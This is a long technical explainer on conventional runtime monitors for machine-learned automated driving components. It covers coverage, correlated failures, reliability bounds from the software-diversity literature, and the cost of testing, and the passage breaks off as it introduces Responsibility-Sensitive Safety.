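# Conventional monitors for machine-learned driving functions: how far they make up for limited performance

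## How a conventional monitor can lower what is asked of a learned component

Automated driving functions use machine learning to recognise what is on the road and, in some designs, to decide how the car drives. A *learned component* is any part of the driving system trained on data, from a single pedestrian detector to a network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed. Some of the mistakes these components make are *hazardous errors*, which are outputs that would lead to a crash or another specified harm if nothing intervened.

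Engineers therefore often place a *monitor* beside the learned component, a separate, conventionally programmed function that checks the component's output or the vehicle's situation for danger. A *supervisor* is a monitor that can also limit, veto or replace the component's command. Its *fallback action* is what it does when it intervenes, such as emergency braking or a controlled stop. Because a simple function guards a complicated one, engineers need to trust only the simple one to the highest degree. This pattern is older than self-driving cars. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, cite the protection systems of nuclear power plants and the mechanisms that trading venues use to curb extreme price movements.

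If a monitor averts most hazardous errors, the learned component can make more of them before the car crashes too often. Engineers can therefore relax the requirement on the component, and the amount by which they relax it is the *credit* they take for the monitor. Most of the evidence on the subject concerns how much credit they should take for a given monitor.

### A rate that testing cannot reach

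In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take one death per billion miles as a target for cars. At 30 miles per hour, that is one death in 33 million hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round to 10⁻⁷. The examples below use the rounded figure.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour by driving alone. If a fleet drives T hours without one such crash, in traffic that represents later use, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/T. Demonstrating 10⁻⁷ therefore takes 30 million hours, which is about 3,400 years of continuous driving for one car, or nearly three and a half years for a thousand cars. A single crash lengthens the test, and a new software version, strictly speaking, restarts it. This approach is not feasible for rates near 10⁻⁹, because even a billion hours, as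 Bloomfield and Rushby point out, is well over 100,000 years.

Inspection does not fill the gap either, at least not as it does for ordinary software. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. A perception network learns from examples, so there is no specification to verify it against. Nobody can readily trace why it produced a given output. The space of possible images is too large for anyone to validate the whole *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the function is designed for. And a network can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, so the score alone does not reveal the failure.

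Benchmark results are of limited use for estimating crash rates. The best object detector that Ferreira and colleagues list for COCO, a standard image collection, had a mean average precision of about 63%, which does not convert into a crash rate. Most misses in a single image are harmless because the next image corrects them, but a few persist long enough to kill somebody. At 20 images per second, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows one such fatal sequence in roughly 700 billion images. Bloomfield and colleagues, in their 2021 templates, treat converting benchmark metrics into failures per demand as an open problem.

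A detector can miss dark-clothed pedestrians even when every chip and cable in the car works as designed. Such a limit in what a component can do is called a *functional insufficiency*. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, while ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). A monitor for a learned component mostly has to deal with insufficiencies.

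### One braking decision

Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead. The numbers are illustrative, but the chain of functions follows the reference design that Salako and Muhammad describe.

Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) record the scene. The learned component fuses their data, detects and classifies objects, predicts how they will move, and chooses a path. It then outputs *setpoints*, which are the target speed and steering. In this case the network fails to report the pedestrian, and the component makes the hazardous error of keeping the speed setpoint at 15 metres per second.

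In parallel, the monitor receives the proposed path, the car's speed and the raw LiDAR distances. Its only rule is to intervene if anything solid lies in the path at less than the stopping distance plus a margin. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 14 metres to stop. Assuming that processing and building brake pressure take another half second, the car travels 7.5 metres more before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore act by the time the pedestrian is a little under 22 metres away, about a fifth of a second after she steps out.

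An arbitration function then chooses between the two channels. It can pass the learned component's setpoint, reject it, or switch to the fallback, which here is full braking. The brake controller carries out the command it receives.

*Coverage* is the share of hazardous errors that the monitor detects and the fallback action averts in time. If the monitor waits half a second past the last moment when braking could prevent a collision, perhaps to confirm the reading with more scans, the car still brakes but hits the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second (40 km/h). The error then counts as uncovered, even though a log would show a correct detection.

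The opposite mistake is a *false intervention*, in which the supervisor acts although the learned component was behaving safely. False interventions are harder to count than missed interventions that end in a crash because, as Salako and Muhammad stress, a good outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users. An invented log in the same paper shows how similar correct and false interventions can look. In one entry, labelled "correct", the monitor intervenes at 14.9 m/s with an object 23.1 metres away and approaching at 7.5 m/s. In the next, labelled "false intervention", the values are 14.8 m/s, 22.4 metres and 7.3 m/s.

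### The arithmetic of credit

Two terms make up the crash rate of the whole arrangement:

crash rate = rate of hazardous errors × (1 − coverage) + crashes caused by false interventions

If the second term is zero and the target stays at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a learned component without a monitor may commit at most one hazardous error per ten million hours. A monitor with a coverage of 0.9 raises this limit to one per million hours, and a coverage of 0.99 raises it to one per hundred thousand hours. The table also shows what is needed to demonstrate each figure with 95% confidence.

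| Coverage | Permitted hazardous errors per hour | Driving without a hazardous error that demonstrates this rate | Hazardous errors the monitor must avert, without a miss, to demonstrate this coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours | none |
| 0.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours | 29 |
| 0.99 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours | 299 |

A hundred cars can drive 300,000 hours in about four months, but measuring the monitor's coverage on the road can take far longer. As the last column shows, a component that errs once in 100,000 hours needs 30 million hours of driving to produce 300 errors, which is the test the monitor was supposed to spare the manufacturer. The monitor therefore reduces testing only if evidence about its coverage comes from proof, simulation, or errors that engineers provoke on purpose, rather than from ordinary driving.

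The result is also sensitive to small mistakes about coverage. If coverage is 0.98 rather than the 0.99 the manufacturer assumed, twice as many hazardous errors get through. Coverage must also be measured as the share of the learned component's own errors that the monitor handles, which can be far below the monitor's general success rate if both tend to fail on the same scenes. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend safety monitors to reduce trust in learned components, but also warn against assuming that failures are independent.

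The second term covers the supervisor's false interventions. If the supervisor brakes without cause once per 1,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of those events ends in a serious crash, say because a lorry was following too closely, false interventions cause 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour. That is the entire target, which leaves no room for hazardous errors by the learned component. Halving the rate of false interventions frees half the target, and with 0.99 coverage the component may then make 5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous errors per hour.

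A monitor can therefore stop being useful as the learned component improves. Once the component makes only one hazardous error in ten million hours, even a monitor with perfect coverage prevents no more crashes than its false interventions cause at the rate above. If the component improves further, the monitor will cause more crashes than it prevents unless engineers also reduce its false interventions.

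Standards express the credit for a monitor in grades instead of rates. ISO 26262 gives a safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. QM marks requirements that need only ordinary quality management. Under certain conditions, a manufacturer may divide a demanding requirement between two channels, so that a monitor in one channel can allow a lower grade for the learned component in the other.

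### Four places to put a monitor

A monitor can check the learned component's input data, the picture of the surroundings that perception produces, the path the planner proposes, or the final steering and braking commands. Where the monitor sits in this sequence largely determines which errors it can catch.

**Input checks** look for conditions in which the learned component is known to do badly, such as a frozen camera image, a dirty lens or fog. Bloomfield and colleagues call these checks environment guards in the 2021 templates, and their simplest example is a photocell that detects when the light is too poor to fly a drone. Input checks need few resources and can act before any error occurs, but the conditions they detect are only loosely linked to errors. For example, the learned component may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on a clear evening when every sensor is working, and an input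 check would not detect the problem.

**Cross-checks of perception** compare the learned component's account of the scene with another measurement. One version compares LiDAR distances with those from a pair of cameras. Another uses an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into small cells and records which ones contain something solid, without classifying it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) mentions a perception monitor of this type, along with plausibility checks that expose "ghost" vehicles. A cross-check could catch the missed pedestrian, since the LiDAR returns exist whether or not the network reports a person. It helps only if the second measurement is truly separate. Bloomfield and colleagues single out a shared input stream as a source of *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats both the learned component and the monitor. *Dependent failure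 analysis* is the systematic search for such shared causes and for failures that spread from one channel to the other.

A **check of the planned path** tests the proposed trajectory against explicit rules. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose formulas and constraints define, among other things, how much distance a car must keep. These rules are precise and engineers can analyse them on paper, but they depend on accurate input. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors often assume the perception system's estimate of the surroundings is correct. If the path check gets its list of objects from a network that has missed a pedestrian, then even if all its formulas are correct, it will approve a path that hits her.

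**Limits on actuator commands** come last in the chain. They cap the steering rate, reject impossible values, or hold the speed below a maximum that may depend on the weather. Such a limiter needs no perception and can be very simple. It protects against violent or nonsensical outputs, but it lets through a command to hold 15 metres per second on a straight street, even when that command is wrong. The 2021 templates note more generally that a small change in the input can change a network's output from right to wrong, and that the monitor may not detect this if both values lie within the permitted limits.

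Monitors that are easier to make simple and separate from the learned component tend to catch fewer perception errors. Manufacturers can combine monitors at different positions, but a second monitor adds little if it covers the same errors as the first.

### What counts as conventional

A conventional monitor applies rules to quantities whose meaning engineers know, such as distance or speed, and engineers wrote those rules and can inspect them. The monitor may be complicated and use statistics, filters and physical models, as long as its decisions do not depend on behaviour learned in training.

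Many published monitors for machine learning fall outside this definition, such as networks that learn to output a confidence value with each answer and detectors trained to flag inputs unlike the training data. These are a different remedy, supported by different evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a learned confidence value is not a probability, so engineers must find a safe threshold by testing, and must find it again whenever the model changes. Ferreira and colleagues add that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, so how well a detector spots novelty is a poor measure of how well it spots errors.

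The guards in the 2021 templates contain no machine learning, on the grounds that a guard needs more assurance than the sensor it checks and that a trained guard might be impossible to verify. This choice is sensible but hard to sustain in driving, where Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is difficult to build guards that do not themselves depend on AI to perceive other vehicles. If a ten-line braking rule takes its input from a learned object detector, the rule is conventional but the channel still depends on machine learning. Any credit given for the guard must therefore be based on the whole channel from sensor to brake.

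### A car cannot simply be switched off

A reactor protection system can fall back on a shutdown state that is safe in nearly all circumstances, which no car has. An unnecessary shutdown costs money far more often than it causes deaths, so a monitor with such a fallback can be set to trigger at slight signs of danger.

Hard braking on a motorway risks a collision from behind, and a car stopped in a live lane endangers approaching traffic. In a bend or on ice, braking may cause a loss of control. The 2021 templates therefore list guards that intervene too readily as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour, alongside guards that are not sensitive enough. A designer can usually correct either fault by adjusting the guard's sensitivity, but this makes the other fault worse.

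The simplest rule compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle the laser senses. Ferreira and colleagues describe such a requirement for a mobile robot in a factory, where it works because the robot can stop for every obstacle. A road car that stopped for every sensed object would hardly move. It should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow down for a moving car ahead, and a monitor cannot distinguish the two using laser distances alone. Distinguishing them requires a classifier, which at present means a learned component.

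Timing makes this harder, because the monitor must decide whether to intervene while the danger is still some way off, when the evidence for it is weakest. Two cars passing each other properly on a country road approach at perhaps 50 metres per second and miss by a metre or two. One second before they meet, only a slight difference in steering angle separates an ordinary pass from a head-on collision. A rule strict enough to prevent every such collision would intervene at almost every pass.

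### From factory upgrades to learned drivers

The architecture behind most of these designs was originally meant for upgrading industrial software, not for guarding against machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because any change might bring the operation down. Redundant computers did not solve this problem. If three computers vote and engineers upgrade one, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the one still running the old version.

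The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues lets different programs work side by side as long as each satisfies the same safety constraints. It divides the states of the controlled plant into operational states, mishap states in which damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states in between. The *safety margin* is the shortest distance from the operational states to a mishap. If the margin is wide enough, the system can try a new controller and recover if that controller misbehaves. Sha generalised the principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem, which gives the system the features of the high-performance subsystem while keeping the safety of the high-assurance one.

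Later engineers replaced the new controller with a trained network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) pairs the network with a runtime monitor that decides when to switch to a simple safe controller, which typically halts the system or performs a basic safe operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the same parts in its runtime layer. A related arrangement in automated driving is called doer/checker, or doer/checker/fallback when a third channel takes over after a rejection. The checker must recognise unsafe proposals from the doer, which is the learned component, but it does not need to be able to drive.

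Sha and colleagues (1995) assume that the states of the plant are observable. This is reasonable for a tank or a motor with a sensor on it, but it does not hold for a car, where the relevant state includes a pedestrian behind a van whom the car may not have detected. *Certified Control* (2021) argues on related grounds that a classic monitor is unlikely to meet all the demands of autonomous vehicles. It proposes that the main controller give a small monitor a certificate, which the monitor can check without interpreting the surroundings itself. The test case was LiDAR obstacle detection on a race car.

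## What probability theory says about combining a learned component with a monitor

Suppose a learned component makes a hazardous error in one driving situation out of 100, and its monitor misses the danger in one out of 20. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide in one situation out of 2,000. This estimate is usually too optimistic, because rain, glare or a half-hidden pedestrian can make a scene hard for both the component and the monitor.

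### Easy and hard situations

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use *demand* to mean one complete case that a system has to handle, including how it unfolds over time. For a car, a demand is a driving situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at a certain distance and in a certain light. The *demand profile* gives the probability of each demand in actual use.

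Let a(x) be the probability that the learned component makes a hazardous error in situation x, and m(x) the probability that the monitor fails to avert the crash. The averages of a(x) and m(x) over the demand profile are the overall failure probabilities, pA and pM. If the two failures are independent within any one situation, they coincide there with probability a(x) × m(x). Over all situations this gives

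joint failure = average of a(x) × m(x) = pA × pM + covariance of a(x) and m(x)

The second step is true by definition, since a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for the learned component also tend to be hard for the monitor.

An invented example shows how large the covariance can be. Nine situations out of ten are easy and one is hard:

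| Situations | Share | Learned component fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| All | 100% | 0.0109 | 0.059 | 0.0050 |

Multiplying the two averages in the last row gives a joint failure probability of 0.00064, but the true value is 0.0050, nearly eight times as high. The covariance accounts for the difference.

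The effect on credit is just as large. The monitor works in 94% of all situations, but 92% of the learned component's errors occur in the hard ones, where the monitor fails half the time, so its coverage is only 54%. A manufacturer who mistook the 94% for coverage would let the learned component make 17 times as many errors as it could without a monitor, instead of about 2.2 times as many. The monitor is still worth having because it prevents more than half the crashes.

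A much better pair can have the same averages. Suppose 10% of situations are hard only for the learned component, another 10% are hard only for the monitor, and the remaining 80% are easy for both. With the failure probabilities from the table, pA and pM are unchanged, but the probability of joint failure drops to 0.00016, a quarter of the product pA × pM. Coverage rises to nearly 99%. Someone who knows only the two averages cannot tell these pairs apart, although one crashes about 30 times as often as the other.

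### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers first ran into this problem with ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Before accepting a program, the experimenters ran it on 200 random cases. They used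 a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

Twenty-three of the programs, including six that never failed, succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. Yet in some cases eight programs failed on the same input, which would be practically impossible in a million tests if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, in a conclusion quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog.

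The programmers were students who all solved the same problem, and most had worked in computing for only a few months. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The result is good evidence that separate development does not guarantee independent failures, but it does not provide a number that engineers could apply to a car.

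Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. They consider all the programmers who might write a given program. For each input x, a share θ(x) of them would write a program that fails on it. If two programmers are picked at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is the square of the mean failure probability plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, so the programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. Their failures can therefore be correlated even if the programmers do not copy from each other or share a tool. In Knight and Leveson's questionnaire, the programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem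 as the most difficult.

A learned component and a conventional monitor do not come from the same population, so each has its own pattern of difficulty. Littlewood and Miller's 1989 extension of the theory to this case replaces the variance with the covariance used above. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical case for building the monitor differently from the learned component. A camera network needs light from the scene, whereas LiDAR supplies its own, so darkness need not be hard for both, though heavy rain might be. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, doubt that anyone could be certain that a particular pair has a negative covariance.

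Littlewood and Povyakalo also describe an argument they heard from engineers who were licensing a real protection system with two channels. The engineers claimed failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for the channels and multiplied them to get 10⁻⁶. They accepted that the channels might be somewhat dependent, but believed both figures were cautious enough to make up for it. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the engineers were offsetting optimism about independence with caution about the channel figures, without measuring either.

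An assessor can instead state how much they doubt that the channels' failures are "not worse than independent", and then test the whole system. If the two channels have failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, an assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 demands without a system failure to support a claimed system failure probability of 10⁻⁶, while one with 1% doubt needs only 1,055. Most of this reduction in testing comes from the assessor's belief, so that belief needs its own evidence.

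### Why coverage belongs to a pair

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that monitors are no easier to assess than N-version software. In one respect they are harder to assess, because a monitor's input includes the output of the component it checks. Many engineers who distrust N-version programming still accept monitors without question, because checking an answer looks simpler than computing it.

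Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage is a property of a monitor together with a particular learned component, used under a particular demand profile, and cannot be defined for the monitor alone. Suppose two networks drive through the same street. One fails to report a pedestrian, and the other reports her a metre to the side, safely on the pavement. A monitor that looks for LiDAR returns with no reported object nearby would catch the first error but might miss the second, so its coverage would differ between the two networks even though the street is the same.

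Popov and Strigini distinguish two kinds of checker. A *complete checker* has a specification that requires it to flag every wrong output and no correct one. For example, if a program computes a reversible function, the checker can apply the inverse to the output and compare the result with the original input. Such a checker misses an error only if its implementation is faulty. A *partial checker* has gaps in the specification itself. One example checks a program that calculates sines by testing whether the result is greater than 1 or clearly greater than the input. If the program returns 0.3 for the sine of 1, the result passes both tests, although the correct value is 0.84.

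Monitors for driving, such as a cap on speed, nearly always have incomplete specifications. Better programming cannot close the gaps, and neither can a proof that the monitor meets its specification.

Popov and Strigini also warn against a common way of estimating coverage, which is to measure it separately for each category of situation and weight the results by how often each category occurs. In the example above, coverage is 0.99 in easy situations, which occur 90% of the time, and 0.5 in hard ones, so this method gives 0.94. The correct weights are the shares of the learned component's errors that fall into each category. These are 8% and 92%, which give a coverage of 0.54. In general, the common method can either overestimate or underestimate coverage, so it does not provide a safe bound.

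A better learned component can also make the car more dangerous. Suppose a network makes 100 hazardous errors per million hours, and the monitor catches 90 of them. After engineers retrain the network, it makes 50, but the monitor catches 30. The number of errors that get through has doubled from 10 to 20. Popov and Strigini describe how the same thing can happen when programmers fix a fault that the checker used to catch and introduce one that it misses. For learned components, researchers have measured a loss of coverage, the share of errors the monitor catches, after training.

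This is a problem for testers who provoke errors on purpose because natural ones are too rare. Popov and Strigini compare two uses of this technique, called *fault injection*. To learn how a computer copes with cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind. The faults come faster, but their mix should stay much the same, so the measured coverage is likely to hold in operation. Injected design faults, however, may have nothing in common with the real ones, so in principle the true coverage could be anything from 0 to 1. Blurring camera images to make a network fail is more like injecting design faults than increasing radiation, unless engineers can show that the network fails in the same way on clear images.

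### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, can still multiply two probabilities because they replace the probability that the monitor fails with the probability that it is capable of failing at all.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody could plausibly claim to be free of faults, so it had to meet a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel like the secondary system "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it will never fail critically because of a design fault, however long it operates.

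Such an arrangement can fail only if the complicated channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, because a perfect simple channel would have shut down the reactor. In their proof, they assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complicated one does. They then need to find the probability that the complicated channel fails on a given demand while the simple one is imperfect.

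Imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel and is the same on every demand. If someone already knows how often the complicated channel fails, learning that the simple one is imperfect does not change the chance of a failure on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

system failure probability ≤ pA × pI

Here pA is the failure probability of the complicated channel, and pI is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The same step would not work with "the monitor fails on this demand", because such a failure suggests that the demand is hard.

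A finished monitor either has a flaw or does not, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret pI by treating the monitor as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process might have produced. Evidence for a small pI includes a precise specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. If a test reveals a failure, the monitor can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and they require engineers to replace the whole channel.

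Nobody knows pA or pI exactly, and doubt about one can raise doubt about the other. An assessor who sees the complicated channel fail may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the task, and so trust the simple channel less too. Littlewood and Rushby represent all such shared doubts by one number, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if the doubts are justified. The bound then becomes C + pA × pI.

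With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pI = 10⁻², the total, pA × pI + C, is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵ because C is unchanged. Another rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", avoids C. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pI is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

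### Continuous operation and unwanted alarms

A reactor protection system responds only to rare demands, whereas a learned driving function runs continuously. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend their result to *monitored architectures*, in which one channel operates continuously and a monitor can only raise an alarm. Aircraft guidelines already allow a function of the highest grade, Level A, to be built this way from a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor.

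The extended result has one bound for failures that the monitor misses and another for alarms that it raises without cause:

missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F × P₁

unwanted alarms per hour ≤ M₂ + G × P₂

F is the failure rate of the operational channel, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching those failures. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding unwanted alarms, and G is how often it would then raise them. M₁ and M₂ cover failures in shared parts, such as a common sensor. The total risk is the sum of the two lines, each multiplied by the loss from its event.

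Suppose a learned component makes 10⁻⁵ hazardous errors per hour and P₁ is 10⁻³. The product is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would meet the target of 10⁻⁷. But if one error in a hundred comes from a sensor problem that also keeps the monitor from detecting the error, M₁ alone is 10⁻⁷, equal to the whole target.

The second bound matters more for a car than for a reactor. If an unwanted alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing the monitor enough to show that G is around 10⁻³ could relax the requirement on P₂ to about 10⁻³.

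Neither bound protects against a badly chosen rule, as an incident on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997 shows. A monitor on the aircraft classified roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and attributed them to a failed data connection. When the aircraft stalled and actually rolled that fast, the monitor triggered a reset, as its specification required, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

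Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers have to measure the link between a monitored property and the danger it stands for as a reliability, not as perfection, because the link is stronger in some situations than in others. In a car, it might be possible to prove that a program brakes whenever LiDAR returns appear in the path within a certain distance, but how well such returns indicate a real danger depends on the situation.

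Attempts to suppress false alarms can also make one channel depend on the other. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured the fuel and could warn the crew, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. A monitor that may brake only when the learned component reports low confidence would have a similar weakness.

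### When engineers know that the monitor has gaps

Most driving monitors are known to be imperfect, so their probability of imperfection, pI, is 1. To avoid constant false interventions on country roads, the designer has to loosen the braking rule and accept that it will miss some collisions. With pI = 1, the bound pA × pI equals pA, the failure probability of the learned component alone, even if the monitor averts 99% of hazardous errors.

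Engineers can recover some credit by claiming perfection for a narrower task. Let s be the share of hazardous errors that violate the monitor's rule, show up in its sensor data and leave enough time to brake. Assume that all other errors lead to a crash. Leaving shared failures aside, the bound is then

crash rate ≤ F × (1 − s) + F × s × P₁

With F = 10⁻⁵ per hour, s = 0.99 and P₁ = 10⁻³, the first term is 10⁻⁷ and the second is about 10⁻⁸. Even a flawless proof that the program is correct would remove only the second term. The first term depends on s, which is a form of coverage and so also depends on the learned component.

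Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement of perfection itself. They call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its failure probability per demand is below some very small number ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails. If pN is the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

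system failure probability ≤ ε × (1 − pN) + pA × pN

The proof resembles the earlier one. If the simple channel is not quasi-perfect, Zhao and colleagues assume that it fails whenever the other channel does. If it is quasi-perfect, the system fails no more often than the simple channel, whose probability of failure is at most ε. With ε = 10⁻⁷, pA = 10⁻⁵ and pN = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the bound for pure perfection with the same pA and pN.

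In return, assuming quasi-perfection makes long tests more useful. No number of successful tests can distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely, so under the older model of pure perfection the benefit of further testing soon levels off. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, ten million demands without a failure lower the bound for the system to about 10⁻⁶, compared with 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ under pure perfection. With only 100,000 demands, the two models give almost the same result. In principle, a channel can still be quasi-perfect after one observed failure, but Zhao and colleagues' formulas for learning from tests assume no failures.

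This is useful for a monitor that almost never fails but does little for one with known gaps, because ε is not multiplied by pA. It can't be, since all the monitor's rare failures might coincide with those of the learned component. In the example of easy and hard situations, the monitor fails 5.9% of the time, so ε would have to be at least 0.059, whereas the learned component alone fails only 1.1% of the time. The bound therefore again shows no benefit from the monitor, although the monitor prevents more than half the crashes.

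Suppose a car must brake once per hour to avoid a crash. Relying on the monitor's quasi-perfection to keep crashes below 10⁻⁷ per hour would require it to miss at most one such situation in ten million. A monitor that good would hardly need a learned component's help to avoid collisions.

### What the testing costs

A manufacturer with a partial monitor therefore has to measure coverage directly. It can then multiply the probability that the learned component fails by 1 minus coverage to get the probability that both fail. This holds even if the failures are dependent, because 1 minus coverage is the probability that the monitor fails *given* that the learned component has failed.

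The 3/T limit used earlier follows from the chance of seeing no event in T hours. If the true rate is λ per hour, that chance is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T.

To demonstrate a coverage of 0.99, the monitor must avert all of 299 representative hazardous errors. A monitor with a coverage of exactly 0.99 averts n errors in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. For a target of 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, the manufacturer can therefore replace 30 million hours of driving with this test and 300,000 hours without a hazardous error.

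Two claims with 95% confidence each support their product with only 90% confidence, because the two 5% doubts add up. For 95% confidence overall, each claim needs 97.5%, which raises the requirement to about 369,000 hours of driving and 368 errors. This is still about one-eightieth of the driving time needed to support the claim directly.

To be likely to pass such a test, a system must be much better than the test demonstrates. A learned component that makes exactly 10⁻⁵ errors per hour has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without one. For a 90% chance, its true rate must be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A monitor needs a true coverage of about 0.9997 for a 90% chance of averting all 299 errors. If the plan allows for one miss from the start, the test needs 473 errors instead of 299.

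The saving also depends on the 300,000 hours matching later use in their mix of roads, weather and traffic, because a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, as Littlewood and colleagues stress. Reviewers must also recognise every hazardous error, including those that did no harm because the road was empty. If they overlook half of all hazardous errors, the true error rate may be twice what the manufacturer claims.

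A successful driving test contains no errors, so the 299 errors must come from another source. They must be errors that this version of the learned component would make in use, and in the same proportions. They must also be separate cases, because a monitor that handles one scene will probably handle slightly altered copies of it, so ten such copies provide much less evidence than ten different scenes. The monitor must be tested together with the brakes, since late detections count as misses.

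A small gap in the collection of test errors can undo much of the monitor's benefit. Suppose the monitor averts 99% of errors of the kinds the testers thought of, but only half of the other errors, which make up 5% of those in real traffic. Its true coverage is then 96.6%, so about three and a half times as many errors get through as the manufacturer calculated. The manufacturer could not have discovered this from the test results.

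## What can be proved about a monitor, and under which assumptions

A mathematical proof about a monitor can cover every learned component, including versions that engineers have not trained yet, whereas a coverage figure from tests applies only to the monitor and component tested. But the proof's guarantee holds only while its assumptions about sensors, brakes and other road users are true.

### The safe distance in RSS

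*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the fact that no proof can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it. The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, therefore aim for the weaker guarantee that a car never causes a crash. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model turns the legal duty of care into formulas for five everyday rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited.

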